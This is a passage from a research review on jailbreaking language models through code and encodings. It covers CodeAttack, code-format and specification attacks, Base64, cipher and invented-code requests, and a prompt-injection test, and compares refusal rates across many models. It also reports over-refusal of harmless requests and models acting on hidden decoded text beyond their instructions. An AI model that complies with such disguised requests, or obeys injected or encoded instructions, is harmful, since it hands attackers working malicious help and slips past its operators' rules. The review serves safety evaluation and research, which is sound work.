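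This partly supports the idea that a model can enter a code-writing mode in which it refuses less, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the shift causes the lower refusal rate. When they pushed the models along the overall difference between the two kinds of prompt, every refusal they tested disappeared. Random pushes of the same size sometimes did nearly as much. On Llama-3-8B, five of eight random directions removed none of the 58 refusals, but another removed 53.

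The best causal evidence for competing objectives comes from work on prose. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the separate units of a model's attention mechanism. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B, they found some heads that supported refusal (safety heads) and others that supported continuing the text (continuation heads). Under an attack that succeeded 16.0% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat, amplifying three continuation heads raised the rate to 64.2%, while amplifying three safety heads lowered it to 4.4%. These results show that refusal and continuation compete inside at least some models. It is not yet known whether unfinished programs activate the continuation heads more than unfinished prose does. Measuring this would test Ren and colleagues' proposal fairly directly.

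### Does the gap persist in newer models?

The original attack is much less effective on newer models. When Liang and colleagues tested it on eight of them with 50 AdvBench requests, its average success rate was 28.25%, compared with 96.25% for their own adaptive method. They also tested PAIR, an older adaptive attack that rewrites requests in prose.

| Model | CodeAttack (2024 format) | Adaptive attack in code | PAIR (adaptive, in prose) |
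|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 90% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5 chat | 6% | 96% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 100% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 90% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 100% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 96% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 98% | 90% |

Developers may have trained newer models to refuse the published format without making them refuse harmful requests in code more generally. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, the clearest example, succeeded 4% of the time with the published format and 90% of the time with the new one.

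The 96.25% success rate is probably somewhat too high. The attack gets up to five attempts and stops when a language model judge gives a reply a high score on a scale of 1 to 10. The same scores determine success, so a mistakenly high score counts as a success. But repeated attempts explain only part of the result, because the first attempt alone succeeded 75.5% of the time.

The code format accounts for a good part of the attack's success on GPT-4o, where the full attack succeeded 90% of the time and the program alone succeeded 36% of the time. Most of the rest depends on the instructions that discourage refusal, since removing only those instructions lowered the success rate to 32%. This pressure not to refuse is a case of competing objectives, so the two explanations of Wei and colleagues seem to work together here.

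Chen and colleagues used the same harmful tasks in each format, which makes their comparison closer. An automatic classifier labelled the replies.

| Model | Refusals in prose | Prose without risk words | Specification with risk words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 66% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 50% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 41% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 38% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 55% | 9% |

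Removing suspicious words from the prose requests lowered refusals substantially, so these models relied partly on vocabulary. But rewriting the requests as specifications nearly eliminated refusals even when the suspicious words remained. The specifications also differed from the prose in length, the role they gave the model and their demand for code, so the drop can't be attributed to format alone.

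Refusal rates on harmful requests can also mislead, because a model might refuse a format without understanding the request. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with text in which look-alike characters replace ordinary letters. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmful requests in that form, but it also refused 99% of harmless ones. In plain text, it refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap between the two refusal rates.

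Chen and colleagues also tested harmless requests, and the five models refused none of them in either format. Refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests therefore differed by 74 to 100 percentage points in prose, but by only 0 to 9 points in specifications that kept the risk words. The old CodeAttack format had little success on GPT-5 chat and Claude Sonnet 4, but that result also needs to be checked with harmless requests, since a model that refused every program in that format would score just as well.

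Requests *for* code raise a related problem even when they are written in plain prose. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) cites an unpublished benchmark of thirteen code-specialised models, which refused almost all harmful questions that called for a text answer. Their refusal rates were between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points lower on matching requests for working software. Many test sets mix these two kinds of request. In *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), five language models sorted 6,675 prompts from eight such test sets, and a majority of the models labelled 4,748 as requests for code and 1,923 as requests for knowledge. A refusal rate from a test set that is nearly all code requests can't be compared with one from a mixed set.

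Even within requests for code, refusals can depend on seemingly irrelevant details, so no single number describes how well a model refuses in code. *Willing but Unable* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter code model refused about 73% of prompts from one dataset and 5% from another. The prompts in both sets requested the same security flaw with the same instructions, and only the surrounding code differed.

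Even when an attack gets past a model's refusals, the code the model writes may be broken or harmless. Chen and colleagues developed their specifications into an automated attack, sent it to eight models and ran the resulting programs in an isolated environment to see whether they did what the request asked. The average success rate was 28.91% on 160 tasks. The models ranged from CodeLlama-7B to GPT-5.6-terra, so this average mixes old and fairly recent systems. It is not directly comparable with the near-zero refusal rates, which came from a different set of models.

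A small case study suggests that the form of code still affects whether a more capable model refuses. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 refused to help with readable code that behaved like malware, but fully decoded the same kind of code when it was obfuscated, treating the job as forensic analysis. Defenders routinely decode hidden malware, so this may be a sensible distinction rather than a failure to recognize harm.

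## Do models learn to read encoded text from code?

A request in Base64 or a cipher can coerce only a model that can decode it. If models learn to decode from source code, training on a larger share of code should give attackers more formats to use. This is plausible because programs contain many encoded strings, but web pages and emails do too, and strong models can also read newly invented codes.

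### One word in five forms

Base64 writes any data with 64 common characters: the capital letters, the small letters, the ten digits, plus and slash. For example, a computer stores the word "Cat" as 24 binary digits, 01000011 01100001 01110100. Base64 regroups them into four sets of six, 010000 110110 000101 110100, or 16, 54, 5 and 52. Counting from zero through the list of characters gives Q, 2, F and 0. Base64 uses no key, so anyone who knows the scheme can reverse it.

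Hexadecimal represents each stored character as two base-16 digits. An escape sequence puts a marker in front of such a number so that a program or browser turns it back into a character. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The best-known version, rot-13, shifts letters by 13 places.

| Form | "Cat" becomes | Typical places |
|---|---|---|
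| Base64 | `Q2F0` | Images and other data inside source files, web pages and emails |
| Hexadecimal | `43 61 74` | Source files and records of raw data |
| Escape sequence in a program | `\x43\x61\x74` | Text inside source files |
| Escape sequence in a web page | `&#67;&#97;&#116;` | Web page markup |
| Rot-13 | `Png` | Forum posts and puzzles |

Source files contain enough encoded data that some developers filter it out. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a filter for an open code model's training data that removed any file with an encoded string longer than 1,024 characters, or in which encoded strings made up more than half the text. Some shorter strings remained. Two training mixtures with the same proportion of code can therefore contain very different amounts of Base64.

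The same collection also includes programming textbooks, documentation and GitHub discussions. A model trained on it could learn about Base64 from an English explanation that a developer might count as code data.

### Common ciphers are easier for models

Tests with shift ciphers give the most informative evidence on where models' ability to decode text comes from. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 sentences under each of the 25 possible shifts. The same procedure works for every shift, so a model that had learned it should do about equally well on all of them. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three and about half with a shift of 13 (rot-13), but under 3% with any other shift. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with rot-13 and none with any other shift.

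Those three shifts are also the most common ones in C4, a large collection of web pages. People use rot-13 in online forums to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Shifts of one and three appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers, partly because Julius Caesar used a shift of three. So models probably learn these ciphers from forum posts and explanations rather than from programs.

GPT-4 did better on shifts of one and three than on rot-13, even though rot-13 is the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents from C4. A model may also learn more from explanations of a cipher than from ordinary uses of it, because explanations tend to show the plain text next to the coded text, while a forum post shows only the coded text. Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, a few tutorials could matter more than many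 encoded strings in source files.

How well a model decodes a cipher depends on more than how common the cipher is. With rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of jumbled ones, so it was partly guessing likely sentences. The researchers also tested several versions of Pig Latin, a children's word game that moves letters to the end of a word. The models were better at writing the more common versions but showed no significant difference in decoding, probably because the English words are easy to recognize in any version.

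These results come from two models from 2023, which had to answer without working through the steps. McCoy and colleagues note that step-by-step prompting can raise accuracy substantially, so newer models that reason before answering may depend less on how common a cipher is in their training data. The results are also only indirect evidence about Base64, which probably appears in source code far more often than rot-13 does.

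### What models represent about Base64

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found features that respond to Base64 in a tiny one-layer model trained on The Pile, a public mixture of text. Each feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that ideally responds to one kind of text. When the researchers split the model's activity into 512 features, one responded to Base64. When they split it into 4,096, three did: one for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that decode to readable text. A separate feature responded to hexadecimal.

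So even a very small model learns to recognize Base64, and to distinguish some kinds of it, because this helps it predict the next token. This falls far short of decoding, since the features made further Base64 characters more likely, which requires no knowledge of the hidden message.

One of these results weakly suggests a link to code. The feature for readable text responded particularly to the Base64 form of six spaces in a row. Programmers indent code with runs of spaces, but people also use them in web pages and plain text.

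Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of such features, lists one in the much larger Gemma 2 27B with the automatically generated label "base64 encoding". The tokens this feature promotes most include "encoder", "encoded" and "sixty", so it may respond to discussion of Base64 as much as to Base64-encoded text.

None of this shows that models learn to read encoded text from code. Wei and colleagues thought that large models probably learn Base64 in pretraining, but didn't say from which part of the data. *LLMs Understand Base64*, a personal blog post, suggests that they learn it from the many web pages that contain it. Both are guesses, and none of the studies discussed here compares how well models decode text after training with and without code.

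That experiment would be easier than most tests of coercion in one way, because researchers could use harmless strings. The models would need no safety training, and there would be no refusals to interpret. But the models would have to be large enough to decode the strings, which makes each training run expensive. The researchers would also have to decide whether to remove prose about programming along with the programs. If they kept the tutorials, a model might still learn Base64 from them, and if they removed both, they could not tell whether models had been learning it from the programs or the prose.

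### Early attacks needed a capable model

The first results on encoded requests suggested that the attack works only if the model can read the encoding. In 2023, Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful requests in Base64 and asked for the replies in Base64 too. GPT-4 complied with 34% and Claude v1.3 with 38%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo with only 3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's low rate reflected trouble with the encoding rather than resistance to the attack. The researchers classed 91% of its replies as unclear, and it also failed on harmless encoded requests.

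Rot-13 was too hard even for the stronger models. GPT-4 complied with 16% of the requests, but 62% of its replies were unclear, as were 91% of Claude's. Wei and colleagues suggested that a future GPT-5 might be able to follow such instructions.

One Base64 result complicates the usual explanation, mismatched generalization. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 9% of requests and refused 88%, and Claude v1.3 complied with none. If safety training simply didn't reach encoded text, encoding the request should have been enough, but much of the difference came from also asking for an encoded reply.

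GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 53% of the same requests even though it could hardly read them. So GPT-4 may also have refused some because they looked odd, rather than because it had decoded them and recognized the harm.

The other well-known early result is CipherChat, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to Ren and colleagues, the method encodes requests in ciphers such as Morse code and elicits significantly more harmful behavior than the same requests in plain text. But when they retested one version for their CodeAttack study, with a single attempt per request, it succeeded only 9% of the time on average across eight models. The rate was 39% on GPT-4-0613, 19% on GPT-4-1106, and at most 5% on each of the others.

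That average is weak evidence on whether models can be coerced in cipher, because the version of CipherChat that Ren and colleagues retested, SelfCipher, does not encode the request despite its name. It uses role play and examples in ordinary language. The low figure shows that this attack transferred badly to other models and requests, but not how well CipherChat's real ciphers would have done.

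### Codes that no training data contains

An attacker can also invent an encoding and teach it to the model within the prompt. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) tested this with random substitutions for letters. A model can't have memorized these from source code or anywhere else, so it has to rely on a general ability to learn from examples.

This is the best evidence that general capability, rather than training on code, lets models read encoded requests. Training on code may still help indirectly by making a model more capable, but removing encoded strings from the corpus would not stop this attack.

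For comparison, Huang and colleagues tried eleven older encodings, including Base64, rot-13 and Morse code, and counted a success if any of them worked. People checked every reply that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. The table shows success rates on two public sets of requests.

| Model | Invented codes, HarmBench | Older encodings, HarmBench | Invented codes, AdvBench | Older encodings, AdvBench |
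|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 39.7% | 92% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 27.8% | 94% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20.9% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 15.3% | 88% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 28.1% | 66% | 18% |

The invented codes usually got more attempts, but that can't fully explain their higher success rate. On AdvBench, they succeeded against Claude 3 Opus on 94% of requests within six attempts, while eleven attempts with the older encodings never succeeded. By 2024, developers may have trained their models against only the familiar encodings. Some of the older encodings may also have failed because the models couldn't read them.

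Huang and colleagues could make an encoding harder by replacing more letters. On the smaller models, the attack worked best at medium difficulty, when a model could just about manage the encoding. If only a few letters were replaced, the models understood the request and refused, and if too many were, they produced nonsense.

The invented codes also made the models worse at other tasks. Their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell steadily as the codes they answered in got harder. Huang and colleagues suggest that translation uses up so much of a model's limited computation that the model also gets worse at recognizing harm. They call this computational overload and contrast it with mismatched generalization.

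Their results fit overload but don't rule out the older explanation. A harder code is also less like the safety examples, so both explanations predict fewer refusals. The results for Google's Gemini models fit overload less well, because attacks kept working better as the codes got easier, and refusals never rose enough to reverse the trend.

The study's other main claim is that this weakness grows with scale. In a test of 35 requests with six attempts each, the most capable model in each family had the highest peak success rate. The pattern was less consistent in the larger HarmBench test of 320 requests, where GPT-4o mini was somewhat more vulnerable than GPT-4o, and Claude 3 Haiku somewhat more than Claude 3 Opus. This mixed pattern would make sense if u and r in the earlier formula both rise with capability.

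### How newer models handle encoded text

The leading models now routinely read common encodings. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), a study of hidden messages, tested Claude, GPT and Gemini models on texts containing plain Base64 or hexadecimal strings. The models recovered 86 or 87 of 87 Base64 messages and 53 to 55 of 56 hexadecimal ones.

Many small models still can't read encoded text. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) wrote each of 300 harmful requests in seven forms and sent them to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. An automatic judge labeled safe replies separately from replies that misunderstood the request. When the requests were in Base64, the models misunderstood 65.6% of them and gave harmful help with only 2 of 1,500 (0.13%).

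The second number is misleading on its own, as Mistral 7B shows. It complied with 91% of the requests in plain text, so it had little resistance to lose. In Base64 it misread nearly 97% of them, often replying that it had decoded the message and then answering a different question. It answered one harmful request with a recipe for tomato sauce. Across all five models, 343 requests produced harmful help in plain text. In Base64, none of those 343 did, but 299 were misunderstood and only 34 got safe replies.

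The judge tended to label too many replies as misunderstandings, and Maddula did not test harmless requests, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the larger model misread fewer prompts in both the Llama and Gemma pairs. Across all seven forms, Llama 3.2 3B misread 28% of prompts, compared with 14% for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 3 4B misread 17%, compared with 3% for Gemma 2 9B, even though Gemma 3 is newer. This fits the view that decoding depends on general capability, but models of different sizes also differ in their training.

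Reasoning in encoded text is harder than decoding a message, but the tests by Zhu and colleagues, which mostly used ciphers, suggest that the strongest models can now do it fairly well too. The steep losses that Huang and colleagues measured in 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what these models can do.

A model that can use tools may not need to decode anything itself. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) tests how well models analyze malicious scripts. It gives some models tools for decoding Base64, hexadecimal and several other encodings, and tells them not to guess. These models only have to recognize the encoding and pick the right tool. Even the one-layer model could recognize Base64, so for these systems it hardly matters where the ability to decode came from.

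Once a model has decoded a message, it may also act on it. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) tested three models by telling them to decode a Base64 sentence, presented as a riddle, and do nothing else. They decoded it in 99–100% of trials, but DeepSeek-V3.2 went beyond the instruction 35% of the time, GPT-4o 24% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 8%. Under another framing, none of them did so in 300 trials. The content was harmless, so the experiment doesn't test refusals. It does show coercion in the wider sense, because hidden text led the models to do something they had been told not to do.

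It is harder to say how well current safety measures cover common encodings. Gemma 2 9B gave safe replies to 83% of Maddula's Base64 requests, but short refusals counted as safe whether or not the model had read the request. Gemma may therefore have refused some requests without reading them, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in 2023.

Filters outside the model can react to encoded text as well. In an informal test in April 2026, Sweigart sent several assistants a harmless rot-13 message asking them to call him by a certain name (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, 2026). Even models that answer without extended reasoning could read it, whereas GPT-4 could read such messages only about half the time in 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 did not reply because its safety filter paused the chat. The filter may have decoded the message and misclassified it, or it may flag ciphers in general.

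## Do code-specialised models refuse less than general models?

Code-specialised models don't consistently refuse less than general ones. Code Llama complied with more harmful requests than Llama 2 in two early comparisons, but in a later test its largest version refused most of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. These comparisons are also a weak test of the effect of code training, because the two kinds of model usually differ in their safety training.

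### Two models with the same parent

The closest pair is CodeLlama-70b and Llama-2-70b. Meta built both from the same pretrained model, and they are the same size. Ren and colleagues attacked the assistant version of each with CodeAttack, which turns a harmful request into an unfinished program. The margins below are simple 95% intervals that treat the two models' replies as independent samples.

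| Format | CodeLlama-70b | Llama-2-70b | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to prose | 93% | 40% | 53 ± 5 |
| Intermediate | 93% | 90% | 3 ± 3 |
| Furthest from prose | 82% | 70% | 12 ± 5 |

Ren and colleagues highlight the 53-point difference and suggest that fine-tuning a model for a domain may make it less safe in that domain. With 520 requests per format, the choice of requests can't explain so large a difference. But if extra code training had made CodeLlama-70b less likely to refuse programs in general, attacks on it should also have succeeded clearly more often than attacks on Llama-2-70b in the intermediate format. Instead, the success rate against Llama-2-70b was nearly as high, having risen from 40% to 90% when only the way of writing the request changed.

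Part of this is a ceiling effect. In the intermediate format, Llama-2-70b complied with 90% of requests, so CodeLlama-70b could lead by at most 10 points. That makes the format a poor test of which model refuses less, but the result still shows that a model can comply with nearly all requests without being specialised in code. GPT-3.5 and Claude-1, which are general assistants, also complied with about 90% of requests, even in the format closest to prose.

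CodeLlama-70b's 12-point lead in the hardest format may have little to do with refusal. Llama 2 was among the models that often misread that format, and a model trained on more code should misread it less. In the earlier formula, CodeLlama-70b could have a higher u and the same r. Only the result in the format closest to prose is decent evidence that CodeLlama-70b refuses less.

Ren and colleagues did not report how either 70-billion-parameter model responds to the same requests in plain prose. Their closest test used SelfCipher, the role-play attack in ordinary language, which succeeded on 4% of requests to CodeLlama-70b and 0% to Llama-2-70b. Because the attack rarely succeeded on either model, it can't distinguish well between their tendencies to refuse. Still, CodeLlama-70b evidently had some safety training that worked in prose but stopped working when the request was written as a program.

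### Meta's first cyberattack test

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta compared the two families more broadly in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (December 2023). They sent 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks to seven Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT models. Security engineers wrote sentence fragments, combined them into requests in ten categories of attack, and used a Llama model to vary the wording. The requests were in English prose, although many asked for code.

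On average, the models gave helpful answers to 52% of the requests, and Code Llama complied more often than Llama 2. Bhatt and colleagues suggested this was because Code Llama was better at programming, and so more able to comply, and possibly because Meta had given it less safety training.

Bhatt and colleagues' score can't separate willingness to help from programming skill, because they counted a reply as harmful only if it would help someone carry out the attack. If a model agreed to help but wrote useless code, the reply counted as harmless. Better programming therefore raises the score through c, the chance of a usable answer, even if the model refuses just as often. They also counted outright refusals as a step in the scoring, and comparing those counts between code-specialised and general models would be a better test of willingness.

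The choice of judges is another weakness, because both belong to the families under test. If a reply contained no obvious refusal, Llama-70b-chat described what it would mean for an attack, and CodeLlama-13b then decided whether it was malicious. The researchers checked 465 replies by hand and found that 94% of the replies the judges had flagged were helpful to an attacker, and that the judges had caught 84% of all the helpful ones. If that sample was representative, the true average was nearer 58% than 52%. The difference hardly matters for the average, but the comparison between families relies on the judges making similar errors on both. The researchers broke down the judges' accuracy by category of attack, which doesn't show whether they did.

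Code Llama did have some safety training. Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, describe the model as Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, 85% of them related to code. Meta then trained Instruct versions to follow instructions and respond safely. *Code Llama* (2023) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a benchmark of toxic text fell from 22.64% before this last stage to 0.04% after it. It also describes the Instruct models as safer than ChatGPT. These results are compatible with those of Bhatt and colleagues, who compared Code Llama with Llama 2 on a different kind of request. A model can learn to avoid toxic language without learning to refuse help with a cyberattack, so the kind of safety training matters as well as the amount.

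Bhatt and colleagues also found that models that were better at coding suggested insecure code more often. This is a separate problem from coercion, because the models were answering ordinary programming requests that they had no reason to refuse.

### A cautious Code Llama

Meta repeated the cyberattack test in March and April 2024 and reported the results in *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). The smaller Code Llama models still complied relatively often, but the new CodeLlama-70b-Instruct declined to help at a rate close to those of the best models available. Meta's new general models, the Llama 3 family, declined most often.

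Average compliance fell from 52% to 28%, which the researchers took as a sign that the industry was becoming more aware of the problem. That may be right, but the two averages cover different sets of models, because Llama 3 had replaced Llama 2 and Google's Gemini Pro had been added.

The 2024 study also mentions a gap between kinds of request that fell from 0.34 to 0.1. Models had been much readier to help find or survey potential target machines than to help an intruder avoid detection or run code on a victim's system, but by 2024 they treated these requests more alike. The figure is an average over all the models, so we can't tell from it whether Code Llama had caught up with general models.

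These results count against the idea that programming ability alone makes a model comply. Bhatt and colleagues also asked the models to exploit flaws in small test programs. CodeLlama-70b, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 did best, and the first two were also good at refusing to help with attacks. Safety training is the more likely explanation for the difference between the older and newer models, although size may have contributed.

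The researchers also wrote a second set of requests, on a variety of cybersecurity topics, that sounded suspicious but were harmless. CodeLlama-70b refused 70% of them, while several other models refused fewer than 15%. Part of its good score on real attacks may therefore reflect a tendency to refuse anything that sounded like hacking.

CodeLlama-70b refused most borderline requests written in prose, yet in CodeAttack it complied with 93% of the harmful requests that Ren and colleagues wrote as programs. A general unwillingness to refuse can't explain both results. Mismatched generalization fits them much better, since the model's safety training seems to have covered prose about hacking but missed requests written as code. The two sets of requests covered different subjects, which weakens the comparison, but many of those in CodeAttack were on topics that models routinely refuse in prose.

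The 2024 study also tested coercion in the wider sense. Bhatt and colleagues gave each model an operator's rule, such as keeping a password secret, and then tried 15 kinds of prompt injection, in which the input contains instructions to break the rule. They report in their abstract that 26% to 41% of these attempts succeeded, depending on the model, but elsewhere they give 17.1% as the lowest rate. Code-specialised models can therefore have done at most about 24 percentage points worse than general ones. The researchers noticed that larger models tended to resist better.

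### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

A model may refuse to explain how to record someone's keystrokes but still write a program that does it. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, argue that tests should separate requests for code from requests for knowledge, because malicious code may be ready to run, while a person still has to apply the knowledge. A single refusal rate covering both kinds of request can hide a serious weakness in either.

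To separate requests for code from requests for knowledge, Young and Moody collected 3,133 requests from four public test sets. Five language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next) labelled each request, and the majority decided. All five agreed on 69.3% of the requests. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.876. After some final checks, the collection contained 1,554 requests for code and 388 for knowledge.

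Young and Moody later tested whether the distinction depended on their choice of judges. They expanded the collection to 6,675 requests and used a mostly new panel. The old and new panels gave the same label to 94.45% of the requests that both had seen. Young and Moody describe the panels as having no judge in common, but Qwen3-Coder-Next served on both. The test is still a good one because four of the five judges were new. Agreement on the whole expanded collection was lower, with a kappa of 0.767, partly because some of the added test sets consist almost entirely of requests for code. Kappa can be low when nearly all items belong to one category, even if the judges usually agree.

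This work shows that language models can tell the two kinds of request apart, but not whether they refuse them at different rates. The main evidence on refusal rates is Young and Moody's own unpublished benchmark, cited in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*. In it, thirteen code-specialised models all refused requests for code less often than the other kind, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

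The design's advantage over comparing Code Llama with Llama 2 is that each model serves as its own control, so a model with little safety training of any kind wouldn't show a gap just for that reason. The size of the gap varied enormously across the thirteen models, even though all were specialised in code. Something other than the specialisation must explain much of that variation, and differences in safety training are an obvious candidate.

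One reason for caution is that outsiders can't easily check how replies were judged in an unpublished benchmark. Another is that the 388 knowledge requests in the first collection all came from AdvBench, the public set that Ren and colleagues used, while the code requests came from all four sets. Young and Moody planned to make comparisons within AdvBench, which would remove this difference in source. But AdvBench covers subjects such as bombs and fake news as well as hacking. A model that refuses to discuss bombs but agrees to write a keystroke recorder may be reacting to the subject as much as to the request for code. In a tighter test, researchers would ask for both an explanation of each malicious program and the program itself.

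### Do general models have the same gap?

All thirteen models were code-specialised, so the result can't show that specialising in code causes the gap. Young and Moody argue that coding models should have to meet a higher standard than general assistants, because a single failure can produce a working weapon. They add that existing benchmarks can't yet show whether coding models meet that standard.

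Some evidence suggests a similar gap in general models. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that harmful content was more intense in answers written as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, for every model and topic it tested. Mixtral 8x7B, a general model, gave the most intense answers on subjects including cybersecurity and chemical weapons. These results measure how harmful the answers were, not how often the models refused. Pseudocode about a chemical weapon is also closer to written instructions than to software. Still, the results show that a general model can also become more harmful when it answers in a code-like form.

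The specification experiments by Chen and colleagues compare the two kinds of model more directly, because one of the five open models they tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, was code-specialised. Rewriting malicious requests as engineering specifications nearly eliminated refusals in both that model and the four general ones. When they kept the requests in prose and only removed suspicious words, the code-specialised model refused more often than any of the others.

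All of these general models were trained on some code, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of code training. "General" describes a model's intended use and is a poor guide to how much of its training data was code. A modest amount of code might produce the whole effect, with further code adding nothing, and comparing specialised models with general ones would miss this.

### How much do models differ for other reasons?

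Refusal rates vary so much among general models that a difference between one general model and a code-specialised model may mean very little. Young and Moody cite results from CySecBench, a large set of cybersecurity requests, in which attackers got past Claude's refusals 17.4% of the time and Gemini's 88.4%. Both are general assistants, and the difference between them is larger than any Ren and colleagues found between CodeLlama-70b and Llama-2-70b.

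Whether a model refuses seems to depend more on who made it than on whether it specialises in code. *Code Red!* (2025) tested a wide range of models on harmful programming requests and found that those from the same family or organisation tended to behave alike. Code-specialised models were not consistently better or worse than the others. The Hermes models, which are fine-tuned versions of other companies' models, were among the most likely to give harmful answers.

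Refusal also varies a great deal with model size. *Willing but Unable* tested three sizes of the code-specialised model Qwen2.5-Coder on requests for code with security flaws. The 3-billion-parameter version refused 0% of prompts from one dataset and 6.7% from another, while refusals by the 14-billion-parameter version reached 100%. A study could therefore find that code models refuse rarely or often depending only on the size it tests. The larger model also refused more, which is the opposite of what one would expect if better programming ability always made models more compliant.

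Refusal rates from different sets of requests are even harder to compare. According to Young and Moody, models refused about 61% of the plain requests in MalwareBench, a 2025 test of malicious code generation. Disguising the requests with jailbreaks lowered the figure to about 40%. On RMCBench, another malicious-code test, eleven models refused 28.71% of requests on average, and 11.52% when the task started from existing code. A code-specialised model tested on RMCBench would probably have a lower refusal rate than a general model tested on MalwareBench, even if both were equally likely to refuse the same request.

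Finally, a low refusal rate doesn't always mean that a model is more harmful. *Code Red!* reports that Llama 2 and Google's Gemma 2 models, like the Hermes models, rarely refused outright, but tended to give harmless answers instead. A judge that looked only for refusals would group them with Hermes. Ouyang and colleagues found a smaller gap between not refusing and producing harmful code when they tested an attack that hides the harmful aim outside the main instruction. Across five general and two code-specialised models, nearly 80% of requests for malicious programs met no refusal, but only about 65% produced code that matched the malicious aim. If code-specialised models turn more of their unrefused attempts into working programs, a test that counts harmful programs will make them look less willing to refuse than they are.

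### Which comparisons hold up?

None of the direct comparisons varies only code training. The table shows how they differ on the two most important points. In the last row, from *MOCHA* (2025), a small code-specialised model rejected more malicious coding requests than a general model of the same size.

| Comparison | Which refused less? | Same parent model? | Same safety training? |
|---|---|---|---|
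| CodeLlama-70b and Llama-2-70b, CodeAttack | The code model, clearly in one format | Yes | Unknown |
| Code Llama and Llama 2, Meta's 2023 test | Probably the code models | Yes | Possibly less for Code Llama |
| CodeLlama-70b and leading general models, Meta's 2024 test | About equal on attacks | No | No |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, *MOCHA* | The general model | No | No |

Model age particularly affects comparisons between developers. Llama 3 came out later than most of the Code Llama models, when developers were apparently paying more attention to cyberattacks. A newer general model may refuse more because of that attention, whatever the effect of training on code. Comparing a recent code-specialised model with an old general one could skew the result in favour of code.

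The CodeAttack pair is the most reliable comparison. The two models have the same parent model and the same size, and GPT-4 judged both. Because they share a parent, chance differences between initial pretraining runs can't explain a gap between them. Chance in later training still could, because there is only one model of each kind, and Chang and colleagues found that even the order of the safety-training examples affects how often jailbreaks work. The two models also differ in their total amount of training, so even a real difference might come from additional training of any sort rather than from code in particular.

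Training order is less of a problem for this pair. Meta trained Code Llama on code first and produced the safer Instruct versions afterwards, so the extra code could not have erased refusals learned in safety training. Other code-specialised models may have been trained in the opposite order, in which case the code training might have erased some refusals.

Comparisons within a single model are more reliable, because they don't depend on two developers using the same safety training. CodeLlama-70b was cautious with prose requests but complied in CodeAttack, which suggests that its refusals don't extend fully to code. The thirteen-model benchmark suggests that requests for code are a weak point too, if its results still stand after publication. But general models show similar weaknesses, so neither result can be attributed to the extra code that specialised models are trained on.

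Researchers could improve on the CodeAttack pair without pretraining a model from scratch. Meta released base versions of both Llama 2 and Code Llama, which have not been trained as assistants. Giving both the same safety training, with several random seeds, would remove the most serious confound. Researchers could then send each model the same harmful requests in prose and as programs, along with harmless requests to detect models that refuse everything. If Code Llama still refused fewer harmful requests, its additional training would be the likely cause. To show that the code in that training was responsible, researchers would also need a Llama 2 model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary text.

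## What happens when code is left out of pretraining?

In the one set of pretraining runs that allows the comparison, leaving out code made almost no difference to how often jailbreaks worked. An automatic judge found no refusal in 54.5% of replies from models trained on a general corpus and 53.6% of replies from models trained on the same corpus without code. Noise could still hide a modest effect. The jailbreaks were mostly in prose, so this is weak evidence about requests written as programs.

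### Five versions of one corpus

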